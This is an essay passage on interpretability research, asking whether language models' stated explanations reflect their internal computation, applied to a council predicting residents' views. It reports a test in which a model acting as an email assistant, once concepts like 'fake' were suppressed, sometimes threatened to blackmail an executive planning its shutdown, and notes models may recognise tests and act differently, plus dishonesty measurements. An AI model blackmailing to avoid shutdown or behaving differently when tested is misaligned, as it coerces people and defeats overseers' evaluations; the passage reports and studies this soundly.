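A model can write a case for one side while its internal activity shows signs of conflict. In an experiment on preferences, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no obviously correct answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then started its response with the option it had previously rejected. In 88 per cent of cases, it went on to argue for that option, and a reader would have seen nothing unusual. Inside the network, however, the word "BUT" scored highly just after the choice, much more so than when the response began with the preferred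 option. Such a signal might help the council tell when a model's prediction about residents differs from its own opinion, but it wouldn't show which is closer to what residents would think.

Internal evidence may also show that a model treats tests differently from ordinary use, which would undermine a bound based on sampling. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down, but never did. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared among its concepts as it read the emails, and when the researchers suppressed these and similar concepts, it sometimes threatened blackmail. If a model can recognise a test of its explanations, 300 clean results may show only how it explains itself in tests.

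Training could also bring a model's explanations and its computation closer together. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles, but not on the task itself. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, then fell from 0.25 to 0.07 in a test where an earlier part of the work included a made-up software bug. Suppressing concepts related to ethics and reflection brought the score back up to 0.22. So training a model on what it would say can change how it behaves even when it doesn't say it. This is welcome for honesty but carries a risk for predictions. A model trained to talk about fairness when explaining public opinion might start to predict that people care more about fairness than they do, which would make its explanations more faithful but its predictions less accurate.

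Anthropic did most of this research, on its own models. It invited outside experts to comment, and in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that people can observe their own thinking mainly when it is slow and step-by-step, and otherwise often make up an account of it, as in choice blindness. They think language models may have a similar limitation, although there is still little evidence for this. If they are right, a model's explanation would be most reliable for predictions it works out in stages, and least reliable for quick impressions of what a town is like.

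Full access to a model's internal activity would let the council study the model, but not the residents. Suppose two models predict what humankind would endorse in two hundred years. One predicts a world that prioritizes individual liberty, and the other predicts a world that prioritizes preventing suffering. Researchers trace both computations completely and find that the models disagree because they weight the two values differently. The researchers would know why the predictions differ, but they still couldn't tell which weights people would come to endorse.
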